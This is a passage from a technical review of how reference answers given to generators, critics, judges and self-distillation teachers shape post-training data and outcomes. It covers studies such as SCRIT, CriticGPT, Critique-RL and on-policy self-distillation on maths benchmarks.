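A judge can reintroduce the bias even when neither generator has seen the answer. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) took 50 reasoning and maths questions and found two correct responses to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the judge, preferred the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Zhao et al. argue that backtracking is unnecessary on most problems but helps across many, because a model can't predict where it will go wrong. Similarly, in the two-door game, checking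 always scores lower than a lucky guess but scores higher on average than guessing. Grading by the gold answer alone avoids this particular bias.

A less familiar design shows the generator an answer for both responses. For the clips problem, the generator would write one solution towards 72 and another towards 144, a wrong answer that the student has given. Both texts would then state their results early and skip the search at similar rates, so these features would predict little about which text is chosen. Geng and colleagues' experiment with equal numbers of headings suggests that DPO would leave the features roughly unchanged. Writing towards a false result probably also leaves traces, such as one badly justified step, but noticing such a step is close to what the builder wants to teach. However, if the builder adds a loss term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen text, as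 Pang and colleagues did, the student still imitates the answer-conditioned style.

### Reference steps with changed digits

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, took chosen responses from human-written reference solutions and compared ways of making the rejected ones. Each prompt contains a GSM8K problem and the correct steps so far, and the chosen response is the next reference step. In their simplest method, the rejected response is the same step with its digits replaced by random ones. For the clips problem, "48/2 = 24 clips in May" might become "93/7 = 51 clips in May". Every feature that doesn't involve digits is then identical in both responses, so its Acc_f is exactly one half.

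Their other method took the rejected step from a weaker model. Since the weaker model sometimes writes valid steps, they randomised the digits in its steps too. The rejected steps therefore had wrong numbers under both methods, and the main difference was that the weaker model's wording didn't match the reference. The table gives Falcon2-11B's accuracy on GSM8K, which was 54.66% before training and 55.43% after fine-tuning on the reference steps alone.

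| Source of the rejected step | One rejected step per chosen step | Three per chosen step |
|---|---|---|
| Reference step with changed digits | 58.91% | 59.29% |
| Llama-7B | 56.10% | 54.51% |
| Gemma-2B | 53.68% | 51.40% |

The matched pairs did best, even though nobody would make errors like these. Tripling the data helped slightly when the wording matched and hurt when it didn't, as one would expect if the student was learning to recognise the weak model's style. The evidence is limited, because the difference between changed digits and Llama-7B is about 37 of 1,319 test problems, and the Llama-7B data did better on a set of science questions (77.05% to 76.02%).

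### When preferring the informed text helps

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a method in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* that works even though it seems to break every rule so far. They sample several solutions to a problem and keep the correct ones. If there are none, they sample again with the gold answer in the prompt. A copy of the model, fine-tuned on the labelled training data, then merges the correct solutions into one short solution that keeps only their shared steps, called decision pivots in the paper. The short solution is the chosen response, and each correct solution merged into it is a rejected one.

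Every response in these pairs is correct, so correctness doesn't predict which one is chosen. Length and style distinguish chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly, and the model that wrote the chosen responses could always see correct solutions. Yet Qwen3-0.6B improved from 42.0% to 50.4% on logic questions, from 15.9% to 28.6% on medical questions and from 63.6% to 69.2% on MATH-500. Models trained on the short solutions wrote about 750 tokens on average, compared with 1,184 for models trained on ordinary sampled solutions.

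One likely reason is that the short solutions mostly consist of steps the student had already found without help, so they pass the recoverability test. A very small model may also gain simply from being brief. The model's original medical score was below what random guessing would give on questions with four or five options, which suggests it often failed to produce a usable answer. Cho and colleagues don't report separate results for the problems on which the model had to see the gold answer, where the short solution could contain steps the student would never have found. Repeating the procedure brought smaller gains, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 69.9% to 68.3% in the third round.

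### Chosen text that the student would rarely write

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, while the quality of the rejected ones often matters less. This is a good reason to make the chosen response as good as possible. Geng and colleagues found instead that the chosen response only has to be about as good as the student's own, and that beyond this the size of the quality difference between the chosen and rejected responses matters most. Neither finding implies that DPO will make the student write the chosen text.

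DPO lowers its loss whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. If β = 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 20 and that of the rejected response by 60, the difference in reward is 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 4, and the loss is only 0.018. But the chosen response is now almost 500 million times less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that other responses must gain the probability that these two lose, and finds that it moves to responses unlike either.

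The risk is greater if the chosen text was improbable to begin with. The rejected response is typical of what the student writes, so training that makes it less likely also makes much of the student's ordinary behaviour less likely. If the chosen text is far from anything the student would write, it may gain little of the probability taken from those responses. Huang and colleagues give a similar reason for discarding the pairs in which the hint changed the model's predictions most.

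Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Index SLM Technical Report* when they trained a small chat model to refuse unsafe requests. One set of training pairs used human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the model's ordinary responses as the rejected ones. These refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording low probability, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. For the other set, they used a system prompt to make the model write the chosen refusals itself. Training on these avoided both problems, though the report gives no figures for the comparison.

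The chosen refusals were informed because the model that wrote them had an instruction that the student would not have when deployed. The student could still learn from them because the instruction changed the model's behavior without adding to its knowledge. The request itself contains the information needed to judge whether it is unsafe, and a chat model can already write a refusal, so training only had to teach the student to refuse unsafe requests.

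A gold answer in the system prompt is different, even though the resulting text may have a similar perplexity under the student. Suppose a 300-token solution to the cubic equation is ordinary except for the 4 in "Try x = 4", to which the student gives a probability of one in a thousand. That token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 2%. Having the student write its own chosen responses keeps their style familiar, but it doesn't ensure the student could have found the decisive step without the answer.

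## Training critics and judges that have seen the reference

A critic often has to find the error in a solution to a problem it couldn't solve itself. Without a reference solution, many models approve the work, which Tang and colleagues call rubber-stamping. When they gave deliberately wrong solutions to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a leading open model of 2024, its critiques led to a correct repair only 39.7% of the time. Judges without a reference are also lenient. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judge models rated single responses, and their scores clustered near the top of the scale because most responses look strong in isolation.

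Showing the critic a reference solution is an obvious remedy, and it has better evidence behind it than showing one to a generator. But a critic that has seen the reference can also, without understanding anything, write a critique that looks competent.

### Three skills in one critique

A good critic can tell whether an attempt is right, locate the error, and help someone repair it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on versions of all three tasks, mostly with summaries of short texts. They found no clear trend of larger models getting better at explaining the flaws they can detect, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques.

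A reference affects each skill differently. The attempt at the clips problem that doubles 48 instead of halving it ends with 144. A critic that has only the gold answer, 72, can reject this attempt by comparing the two numbers and offer 72 as the correction, without reading the steps. But the gold answer doesn't show which step is wrong. A full reference solution shows this if the attempt uses the same method. If the attempt had gone straight to 48 × 3 = 144, the reference would contain no matching step.

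| Skill | Shortcut with the gold answer alone | Shortcut with a full reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Telling right from wrong | Compare the final answers | Compare the final answers |
| Locating the error | None | Compare the steps, if the methods match |
| Helping to repair it | State the gold answer | Copy the rest of the reference |

A critic that has seen the reference can therefore fake the first skill completely and the third almost completely. Locating the error is the hardest to fake, so it is the best of the three to test when auditing critique data.

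### How SCRIT uses a reference solution

Tang and colleagues' method, SCRIT (short for Self-evolving CRITic), needs no human-written critiques. They started with 452,000 maths problems and had seven models write one solution to each. They then kept problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, which gave them 665,000 attempts, half of them right. The reference for each attempt was another model's solution with the right final answer. The rest of the procedure has six steps:

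1. The critic analyses the reference solution and notes its key concepts, its critical steps and likely pitfalls.
2. It checks the attempt one step at a time and stops at the first error.
3. It gives a verdict on the attempt and names the first wrong step, if there is one.
4. It writes a correction that keeps the attempt's steps up to the error and continues from there.
5. The same model, now without the reference, reads the correction as if it were a new solution. The builders discard the critique if the model finds any error. They call this self-validation.
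6. The builders train the model to write the step-by-step critique, verdict and correction from the problem and the attempt alone.

Correct attempts go through the same procedure, with a different correct solution as the reference. A critic that received references only for wrong attempts could reject everything.

The table compares the model, before and after training, with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model of the time. The first three rows give the share of critiques that end in a correct answer. The last row gives an F1 score, which combines accuracy on right and wrong attempts and is low if either accuracy is low.

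| Test | Before | After SCRIT | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Even mix of right and wrong solutions | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| The original model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| Locating the first error (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

Training closed about two thirds of the gap to o1-mini, averaged over the first three rows, and about one third of the gap on locating errors. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it fits the idea that training with a reference helps models learn to fix errors more easily than to find them.

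The F1 score also credits a critic for locating an error only if its correction is right. Tang and colleagues added this requirement because they found critiques that identified the step human annotators had marked but were wrong about the error in it. In one, the critic correctly flagged the second step of a handshake problem but changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The score allows the critic to be one step off, since annotators could reasonably disagree about where an error began.

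Tang and colleagues also compared three ways of producing critiques, using the same problems and solutions. One, the direct critic, did not see the reference answer. Another, the bug-injection critic, put an error into a correct solution and then critiqued the result.

| Training critiques | Critiques ending in a correct answer | Locating the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 37.8 |
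| Direct critic | 55.1% | 38.7 |
| Bug-injection critic | 49.0% | Unstable |
| Critic with a reference solution | 58.3% | 45.1 |

This is one of the clearest cases in which showing the reference helps, probably because the evidence for a good critique is already in the student's input. Once the critic has used the reference to spot the error in "48 × 2", it can point out that the problem says "half as many", and the student can check this by reading the problem. Such a critique passes the recoverability test even though the critic needed the reference to write it.

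### Critiques that reject only the final answer

Some of SCRIT's critiques approved every intermediate step and then called the final answer wrong. For the clips problem, such a critique would accept 48 × 2 = 96, accept 48 + 96 = 144, and then reject 144. The verdict is correct, so a filter that checks verdicts would keep the critique.

After the builder removes the reference, this critique trains the student to approve a step that contradicts the problem and to reject an answer for no reason visible in the text. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 right attempts, all with critiques that approve everything, and 1,000 wrong ones, of which 300 have critiques that reject only the final answer. If the student can't tell these 300 from the right attempts, the averaging result from imitation learning applies. After approving every step, the student will reject the answer in 300 of 1,300 cases, or 23% of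 the time, whether the attempt is right or wrong.

To do better, the student would have to solve the problem before giving its verdict, or learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, such as awkward fractions. The critic in the data compared the answer with the reference, and the student is learning to imitate that comparison without seeing the reference.

Self-validation can catch many of these critiques because, if the critic approved every step, SCRIT's correction keeps them all and changes only the result. The correction then reads 48 × 2 = 96, followed by 48 + 96 = 72. A model without the reference has a good chance of noticing the arithmetic error. Of the 665,000 critiques, 342,000 passed self-validation. The pass rate was 91.8% on GSM8K but only 27.1% on olympiad problems. Tang and colleagues then trained on 170,000 of the critiques that passed, balanced between right and wrong attempts.

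To test this filter, they trained on 10,000 critiques with and without it. Dropping it lowered the share of correct repairs from 56.8% to 56.0% and the F1 score for locating errors from 40.2 to 37.2. The original model had scored 53.0% and 37.8. So without the filter, training on informed critiques still improved repair by three percentage points but made the model no better at locating errors.

The filter checks only the correction, so a critique can blame the wrong step and still pass if the critic copies the rest of the reference. The checker is also a critic that can't see the gold answer, so it tends to approve solutions too readily, which is the problem the reference was meant to fix. It does offer some protection when the gold answer is wrong, because it can't favor a bad derivation for reaching the expected number. Tang and colleagues needed that protection because a model had produced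 their gold answers, and only about 85% of the 100 that people checked were correct.

Self-validation also removes most of the hardest problems, but this may do little harm. The F1 score rose to 42.3 when Tang and colleagues chose training problems on which the seven models had mostly agreed, and fell to 38.1 when they chose those with the most disagreement.

### Errors that someone inserted

Someone building training data for a critic can know exactly where an error is by inserting it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, which they describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also asked the contractors to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries.

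The critic then wrote several critiques from the question and the altered code, without seeing the bug description. The contractors ranked these critiques together with one based on their own description, and a reward model learned from the rankings. So the privileged information went mainly to the people who compared the critiques, not to the model that wrote them. The contractors knew where the error was and what caused it, which they couldn't have learned from a gold answer. The contractor's own critique, included in each ranking, also drew on this information, and contractors tended to rate it more highly than independent raters did.

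Raters preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code had naturally occurring errors. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

Bug injection probably worked better here than in SCRIT because the bugs were different. In SCRIT a model inserted them, and they were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. A critic trained on them can learn to look for only those errors. McAleese and colleagues required their contractors to come up with bugs that a critic would miss. To check that the edits weren't obvious, they also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly at this, and larger ones did better, either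 because they recognised the bugs or because the edits left other traces.

Inserted bugs were still harder to spot and more severe on average than natural ones. Almost all the training data contained one, which could teach a critic to always find something wrong. CriticGPT did report imaginary bugs much more often than people did, but the inserted bugs are unlikely to be the main cause, because ChatGPT without the special training reported imaginary bugs even more often.

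### Rewarding critics for what happens next

A critic can also learn from the gold answer without any model seeing it. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an actor model attempts a problem, the critic comments, and the actor revises. A program compares both of the actor's answers with the gold answer, and reinforcement learning rewards the critic based on the results. The critic sees only the problem and the attempt, in training and in use.

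The natural reward for a critic is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 otherwise. Xi and colleagues found that this produced critics that preserved right answers but seldom fixed wrong ones. They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right one. This produced critics that fixed wrong answers but also made right ones wrong.

A calculation shows why. Suppose 66% of attempts are right, which is roughly the actor's accuracy on GSM8K in their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model. Suppose also that the critic can't tell right attempts from wrong ones, and that asking for a revision fixes 20% of the wrong attempts and spoils 20% of the right ones.

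| What the critic always does | Average reward for a right final answer | Average reward weighted towards fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Ask for a revision | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Each reward favours a different blanket policy. A critic that could tell correct answers from incorrect ones would beat both policies under either reward, but the reward depends on the actor's revision, so it trains that skill only indirectly.

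Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards the critic only for a correct verdict on the original attempt. The second rewards it for a correct revised answer and, by a smaller amount, for a correct verdict, with a penalty for moving far from the first-stage critic. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH test.

| Critic | Correct verdicts | Actor's accuracy after revision |
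|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuned on sample critiques | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Rewarded only for the actor's results (the best earlier method) | 69.3% | 46.1% |
| Two stages, no verdict reward or penalty in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% |
| Two stages in full | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Verdicts improved by 16 points over fine-tuning, but the actor's accuracy improved by only about four. Knowing that an attempt is wrong doesn't help much if neither model can fix it. Xi and colleagues also tested the critics with an outside check that told them whether the attempt was right, and their own critic still gave the most useful feedback. Neither reward depends on whether the critic correctly identifies the faulty step, and an actor may get the right answer on a second try even after a critique that blames the wrong line.

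Bad feedback can make a model's answers worse than no feedback. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions those answers had to follow. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the requirements it had missed raised it to 90%. That judge had less information than an answer-blind critic, which is shown the problem.

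*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the gold answer to filter critiques from a model weaker than the one being criticised. The weak critic comments without seeing the answer, and the strong model revises. Jin and colleagues keep the critique if the revision is correct and the critique meets a written standard of relevance and usefulness. The strong model then trains by self-distillation, with the critique as extra context for the teacher. They call this on-policy critique distillation, because the training text comes from the student's own attempts.

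The second check is necessary because a correct revision is weak evidence that the critique was useful. The original attempt may already have been right, or the strong model may have found the error by itself after a comment as vague as "check your reasoning". Jin and colleagues showed separately that a critique's content matters. With 16 tries per question on GPQA-Diamond, the strong model alone solved 83.8% of questions at least once. This rose to 92.4% with critiques they picked in hindsight as helpful, and was 83.3% with those they picked as harmful.

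Training with the filtered critiques raised accuracy on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best point in training but fell to 39.3% by the end. The method looks promising for instruction following, but the gain on scientific reasoning may be mostly noise.

### Judges with right, wrong and missing references

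A judge needs only the first of the three skills, so a reference that lets it compare answers serves the builder's purpose. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) studied how much judges depend on references. They corrected the faulty reference answers in MT-Bench, an established set of test conversations, and added 160 business and finance questions with references written by human experts. People then graded 1,200 model responses.

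Without a reference, the judges' agreement with these people depended heavily on whether the judge could answer the question itself. A high average could hide this, because judges did well on the many questions they could answer and poorly on the hardest ones. References the judge wrote itself helped only on questions it could already answer, while human-written references helped on the others too. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) likewise reports that models given a reference could accurately judge answers to questions they had themselves answered wrongly.

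Part of this agreement comes from sharing an answer key. Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to grade as if the reference were correct, even if they noticed a mistake in it. Their guidelines also said to fail a response that reached the reference's answer by steps that disagreed with the reference. Read strictly, this rule would penalise a solution to the clips problem that multiplies 48 by 1.5 instead of adding 48 and 24. A judge that followed it would teach students to prefer one of several valid methods.

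Judges don't always follow a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues' prompt stated that the reference was always correct, but GPT-4o sometimes graded against it. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account, and GPT-4o identified the error and passed a response that contradicted the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this systematically by replacing references with ones the judges would treat as wrong. Even strong judges often failed to grade by the replacement, and changing the prompt helped only a little.

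Whether this is a fault depends on whether the reference or the judge is more reliable. If 15% of references are wrong, as in Tang and colleagues' check, a judge that always follows the reference is misled on those problems. A judge that overrules every reference it disagrees with is only as accurate as its own answers, which may be wrong far more than 15% of the time on hard problems. Builders could instead have someone check the gold answer whenever the judge disagrees with it.

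Kumar and colleagues found that references helped judges on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. They scored each judge by averaging how often it flagged faulty text and how often it left sound text alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On summaries, a judge scored 0.565 when it saw only the summary and 0.552 when it also saw a correct reference summary. Giving the judge the news article raised its precision, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A judge that looks for resemblance to the reference will object to true statements that the reference omits. Shi and colleagues told their judges to pick the response closer to the reference, so their gains depend on having a reference whose content and quality are worth copying.

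Verdicts from a judge that has seen the reference can safely be used to select training text, within the limits of the references. Training an answer-blind judge to reproduce those verdicts is riskier. Its target is a single word, with no explanation of how the informed judge reached it. The new judge can learn to check answers by solving the problems it is able to solve. On the rest, it is in the same position as the critic that learned to approve every step and reject the last line.

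## Letting an informed teacher score the student's own attempts

In on-policy self-distillation, the method of Zhao and colleagues, the student writes an attempt, and a teacher scores every token. The teacher is a copy of the same model that has the reference solution. A one-word verdict wouldn't identify which of the attempt's several hundred tokens to change. The teacher writes no training text, so the answer can't corrupt the data in the most obvious way. Six papers from the second half of 2026 have tested the method. Together, they found that it can make reasoning models worse, and that much of its benefit often remains when the teacher has no reference or the wrong one.

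### How the scoring works

The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model. Besides the problem x and the reference solution y*, its input includes an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It processes the student's attempt ŷ as if it had written that text itself, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|\hat y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,y^\star,\hat y_{<n})\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

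Here p_θ is the student, p_0 is the teacher, and |ŷ| is the number of tokens in the attempt.

Suppose the student has written "In May she sold 48" on the clips problem. For the next token, it gives "×" a probability of 0.6 and "/" 0.4. The teacher, which sees the reference, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A training step changes each token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, in proportion to the difference between the teacher's probability and the student's. So the logit for "/" rises and the logit for "×" falls, whichever one the student wrote next.

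The student doesn't learn to recite the reference, because the reference's wording is never a training target. If the student finds the total by multiplying 48 by 1.5, the teacher scores the tokens of that calculation, even though the reference adds 48 and 24. If the student has written 96 for May, the teacher has to continue from 96, and may raise the probability of going back to correct it. The student trains on situations it creates itself, which avoids exposure bias. But the reference can still influence the student through the teacher's probabilities. After "Try x =" in the cubic equation, an informed teacher may put most of its probability on 4, and the student gets no more explanation for trying 4 than it would from an informed solution.

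### Token scores as preferences

DPO learns from one comparison between two whole responses. In self-distillation, every position supplies a comparison among all the tokens that could come next. The simpler version of the method uses only the score A_n of the token that the student wrote, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. At the start of training, when both have the same parameters, the scores of a whole attempt add up to

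$$\sum_n A_n=\log\frac{p(\hat y\mid x,y^\star)}{p(\hat y\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(y^\star\mid x,\hat y)}{p(y^\star\mid x)}$$

The second equality follows from Bayes' rule if the teacher's predictions are the student's own, correctly updated on the reference. An attempt's total score then measures how much the attempt raises the probability of the reference solution. An attempt that goes wrong in its last line could still earn credit for the lines before it, whereas rejection sampling would discard the whole attempt.

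A prompted model need not follow Bayes' rule, as with the hinted generator in STaR. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, describe what an ideal teacher would do instead. Let R(ŷ) be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The ideal teacher π* multiplies the probability of every right attempt by the same factor, e^{1/β}, and then divides all probabilities by a constant Z so that they sum to 1. Moving the student towards this teacher gives

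$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\Vert p_\theta)=\frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}\big[e^{R(\hat y)/\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\hat y)\big]=\frac{e^{1/\beta}-1}{Z}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}[R(\hat y)]$$

The last step holds because e^{R/β} equals 1 + (e^{1/β} − 1)R when R is 0 or 1, and the average of ∇log p_θ is zero. The right-hand side is the direction that raises accuracy fastest, so imitating the ideal teacher amounts to reinforcement learning.

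Adhinarta and colleagues then compared real teachers with this ideal. On four sizes of Qwen3 model, a step of reinforcement learning on the training problems pointed slightly towards higher accuracy on new competition problems, while all 24 versions of self-distillation pointed slightly away from it. Still, some of those versions later raised accuracy far more than reinforcement learning did, so the direction of the first step predicts the result poorly.

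### A cap that can reverse the signal

Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher's and student's predictions differed more on style words, such as "wait" and "so", than on mathematical words. For Qwen3-1.7B, the mean KL was 0.85 on style words and 0.14 on mathematical ones. They capped how much each possible token can add to the KL so that style would not dominate the training signal, and this stabilised training.

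The cap can also push the student away from the teacher. In the clips example, "/" adds 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) = 0.73 to the KL, and "×" adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) = −0.18. With a cap of 0.05, the term for "/" stays at 0.05 when the student changes slightly. The term for "×" is below the cap and still falls as "×" becomes more likely, so the capped loss nudges the student towards the wrong operation. Small disagreements behave normally, but the update can go against the teacher when the teacher gives a token a much higher probability than the student does. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but it could help explain why the content of the reference often matters so little.

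### When the student already thinks at length

Many current models can think before answering, meaning they first write a long draft in which they try approaches, check results and change course. Qwen3 models can do this or answer directly. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues had the student answer directly during training but switched thinking on for the teacher. They then tested the student with thinking on, using three mathematics competitions of 30 problems each (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025).

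After 100 steps of self-distillation, average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 42.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 61.2% to 61.4% for the 4B model, and from 61.8% to 63.4% for the 8B model. The best results from reinforcement learning were 37.7%, 62.7% and 64.0%, so only the smallest model clearly did better with self-distillation. But self-distillation used much less compute, because it needed only one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight of up to 16,000.

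In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied the method to students that also think during training. They used 15,000 maths problems, gave the teacher the full reference solution, and tested on the same three competitions.

| Student | Before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
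| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

Kaur and colleagues trained each of the five models with three random seeds, and all 15 resulting students scored below the model they started from. The drop was statistically significant for the four Qwen models but not for OLMo. In a separate run with Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell to 53.2% when the student's thinking was on during training but stayed at 59.0% when it was off.

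One experiment tested whether the reference or the distillation was at fault by having the larger Qwen3-8B score the attempts of Qwen3-1.7B. Training on these scores raised the student's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher had no reference, but lowered it to 35.0% when the teacher had one. The rise is within the margin of error, but the 4.2-point gap between the two trained students is not. This is the best evidence that the reference does harm, because only the reference differed between the two runs.

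### Fewer second thoughts

Kaur and colleagues' proposed explanation is that an informed teacher discourages the student from reconsidering. Like the teacher in the two-door example, a model that already has the solution gains nothing from checking. It therefore gives words such as "wait" and "maybe" a low probability, and the student learns to use them less.

They scored the same attempts with and without the reference in the teacher's input. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student had written "But wait". The informed teacher gave "wait" a log-probability 4.97 below the student's, making the word about 144 times less likely. It also penalised "but" and "Maybe" in an attempt that reached the right answer. Without the reference, the larger teacher tended to support such words. Its student later used "wait" 3.79 times per 1,000 tokens, about as often as the original model (3.85),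 while the informed teacher's student used it 2.54 times.

The trained models also wrote shorter attempts, averaging 15,391 tokens across the five self-distilled students, down from 19,395. Words that signal checking became 17% rarer per 1,000 tokens, but words that signal backtracking became only about 2% rarer, so the students backtracked less mainly because their attempts were shorter. Accuracy fell only at high token limits. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained students did as well as the originals or better, and with 32,000 or more they did the same or worse. The teacher's own solutions, written with the reference in view, were also much shorter but still mostly right. The students learned to write shorter attempts without having the reference that let the teacher do so and stay accurate.

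Fuller references did more damage than final answers alone. Students whose teacher saw only the final answer stayed closer to their original accuracy and attempt length. Kaur and colleagues link this to forks, which are positions where several continuations are plausible and the most likely token has a probability below 0.25. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, about 8.3% of positions were forks when the teacher had no reference, and about 3.5% when it had a full solution. For a model that doesn't think at length, the reference hardly changed this share.

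Kaur and colleagues say they haven't established the cause. Some of their results suggest that particular words don't fully explain the harm. With the uninformed larger teacher, a student trained only on reconsideration words scored 38.5%, and one trained on an equal number of random tokens scored 38.6%. The reference made each attempt less reliable but didn't measurably reduce the number of problems the student could solve given several attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the informed teacher's student solved 68.9% of problems at least once, compared with 67.8% for the uninformed teacher's student.

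### Gains that need no reference

An improvement over the original model doesn't show that the reference helped, because distillation changes the student in other ways too. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, separated the two effects with AMPLE-MATH, a set of 5,319 maths problems, each with six versions of its reference that all give the same final answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each version and with two controls, a teacher that had no reference and one that had the answer to a different problem. As in Zhao and colleagues' setup, the teacher had thinking on, while the student answered directly during training and had thinking on at test time. The original model scored about 80.2% on 384 held-out problems.

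| What the teacher had | Average length in tokens | Gain after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | +1.8 points |
| The answer to another problem | 13 | +1.7 |
| The answer only | 13 | +2.4 |
| The central method | 76 | +2.2 |
| The key steps in order | 284 | +2.8 |
| A clean worked solution | 526 | +3.1 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 841 | +2.5 |
| The full reasoning, with its detours | 4,916 | +2.4 |

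The gain without a reference is more than half the size of every other gain in the table. The clean solution beats it by the most, 1.3 points, but that difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. Usefulness also doesn't rise steadily with the length of the reference.

The reference mattered more for SmolLM3-3B, a small model from another developer. After 50 steps, the student whose teacher had the full reasoning scored 2.0 points above the one whose teacher had no reference, but it scored 10.6 points lower when both had to answer directly. By step 100, the students had fallen below the original model with or without a reference, though the full reasoning limited the loss.

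A teacher without a reference can still help because it runs with thinking on, while the student answers directly. Its probabilities reflect how a thinking model would continue the student's text, and training on them may make the model's existing abilities easier to use. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gains were largest on problems that the original Qwen model had failed in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time with thinking on.

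Adhinarta and colleagues found stronger evidence for this explanation. They tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off, where it scored 19.3% before training. A thinking teacher raised this to 33.1% when given the correct reference, 33.2% when given another problem's reference, and 44.6% when given none. When the teacher also had thinking off, accuracy stayed between 19.1% and 20.4% whatever reference it had. The students of thinking teachers had in effect learned to think even with thinking off. Their answers were several times longer, and in the most extreme setting 69.9% of them contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, although the thinking section was already closed. Much of the apparent benefit of the reference in this setup therefore comes from the student learning to think like the teacher.

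### One reference with opposite effects

This doesn't explain why the same method harmed Kaur and colleagues' models. To find out, Zhang and colleagues kept the problems, references, teacher and tests the same but replaced the student's short direct attempts with long thinking ones. The gains turned into declines with all three kinds of reference they tried on Qwen, and with the full reasoning on SmolLM3. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because in both cases the training loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens, which is all of a direct attempt but only the opening of a long one.

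They also tested whether the teacher's scores work as preferences, favouring right attempts over wrong ones. For every problem that the student sometimes solved and sometimes failed, they compared the average token score of the right attempts with that of the wrong ones. When the teacher had the full reasoning and the student answered directly, right attempts scored higher. When the student thought at length, wrong attempts scored higher, so ranking long attempts by these scores would favour wrong ones on average. Because the scores are averaged over tokens, they don't show which tokens caused the difference.

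The teacher penalised reconsideration words in both kinds of attempt, although training on one kind helped the student and training on the other hurt it. So the penalty can't be enough by itself to make a student worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed these words from the loss or gave them less weight, accuracy changed by less than a point, and the students used the words about as often as before.

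That result weakens Kaur and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute it, because Zhang and colleagues ran the test only with students that answered directly. Such students already reconsider less, so they may have less reconsideration to lose. Removing a penalty on a word is also different from encouraging its use. On the evidence so far, an informed teacher reduces reconsideration and its reference harms students that think at length, but whether the reduction causes the harm is unknown.

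### Solutions to other problems

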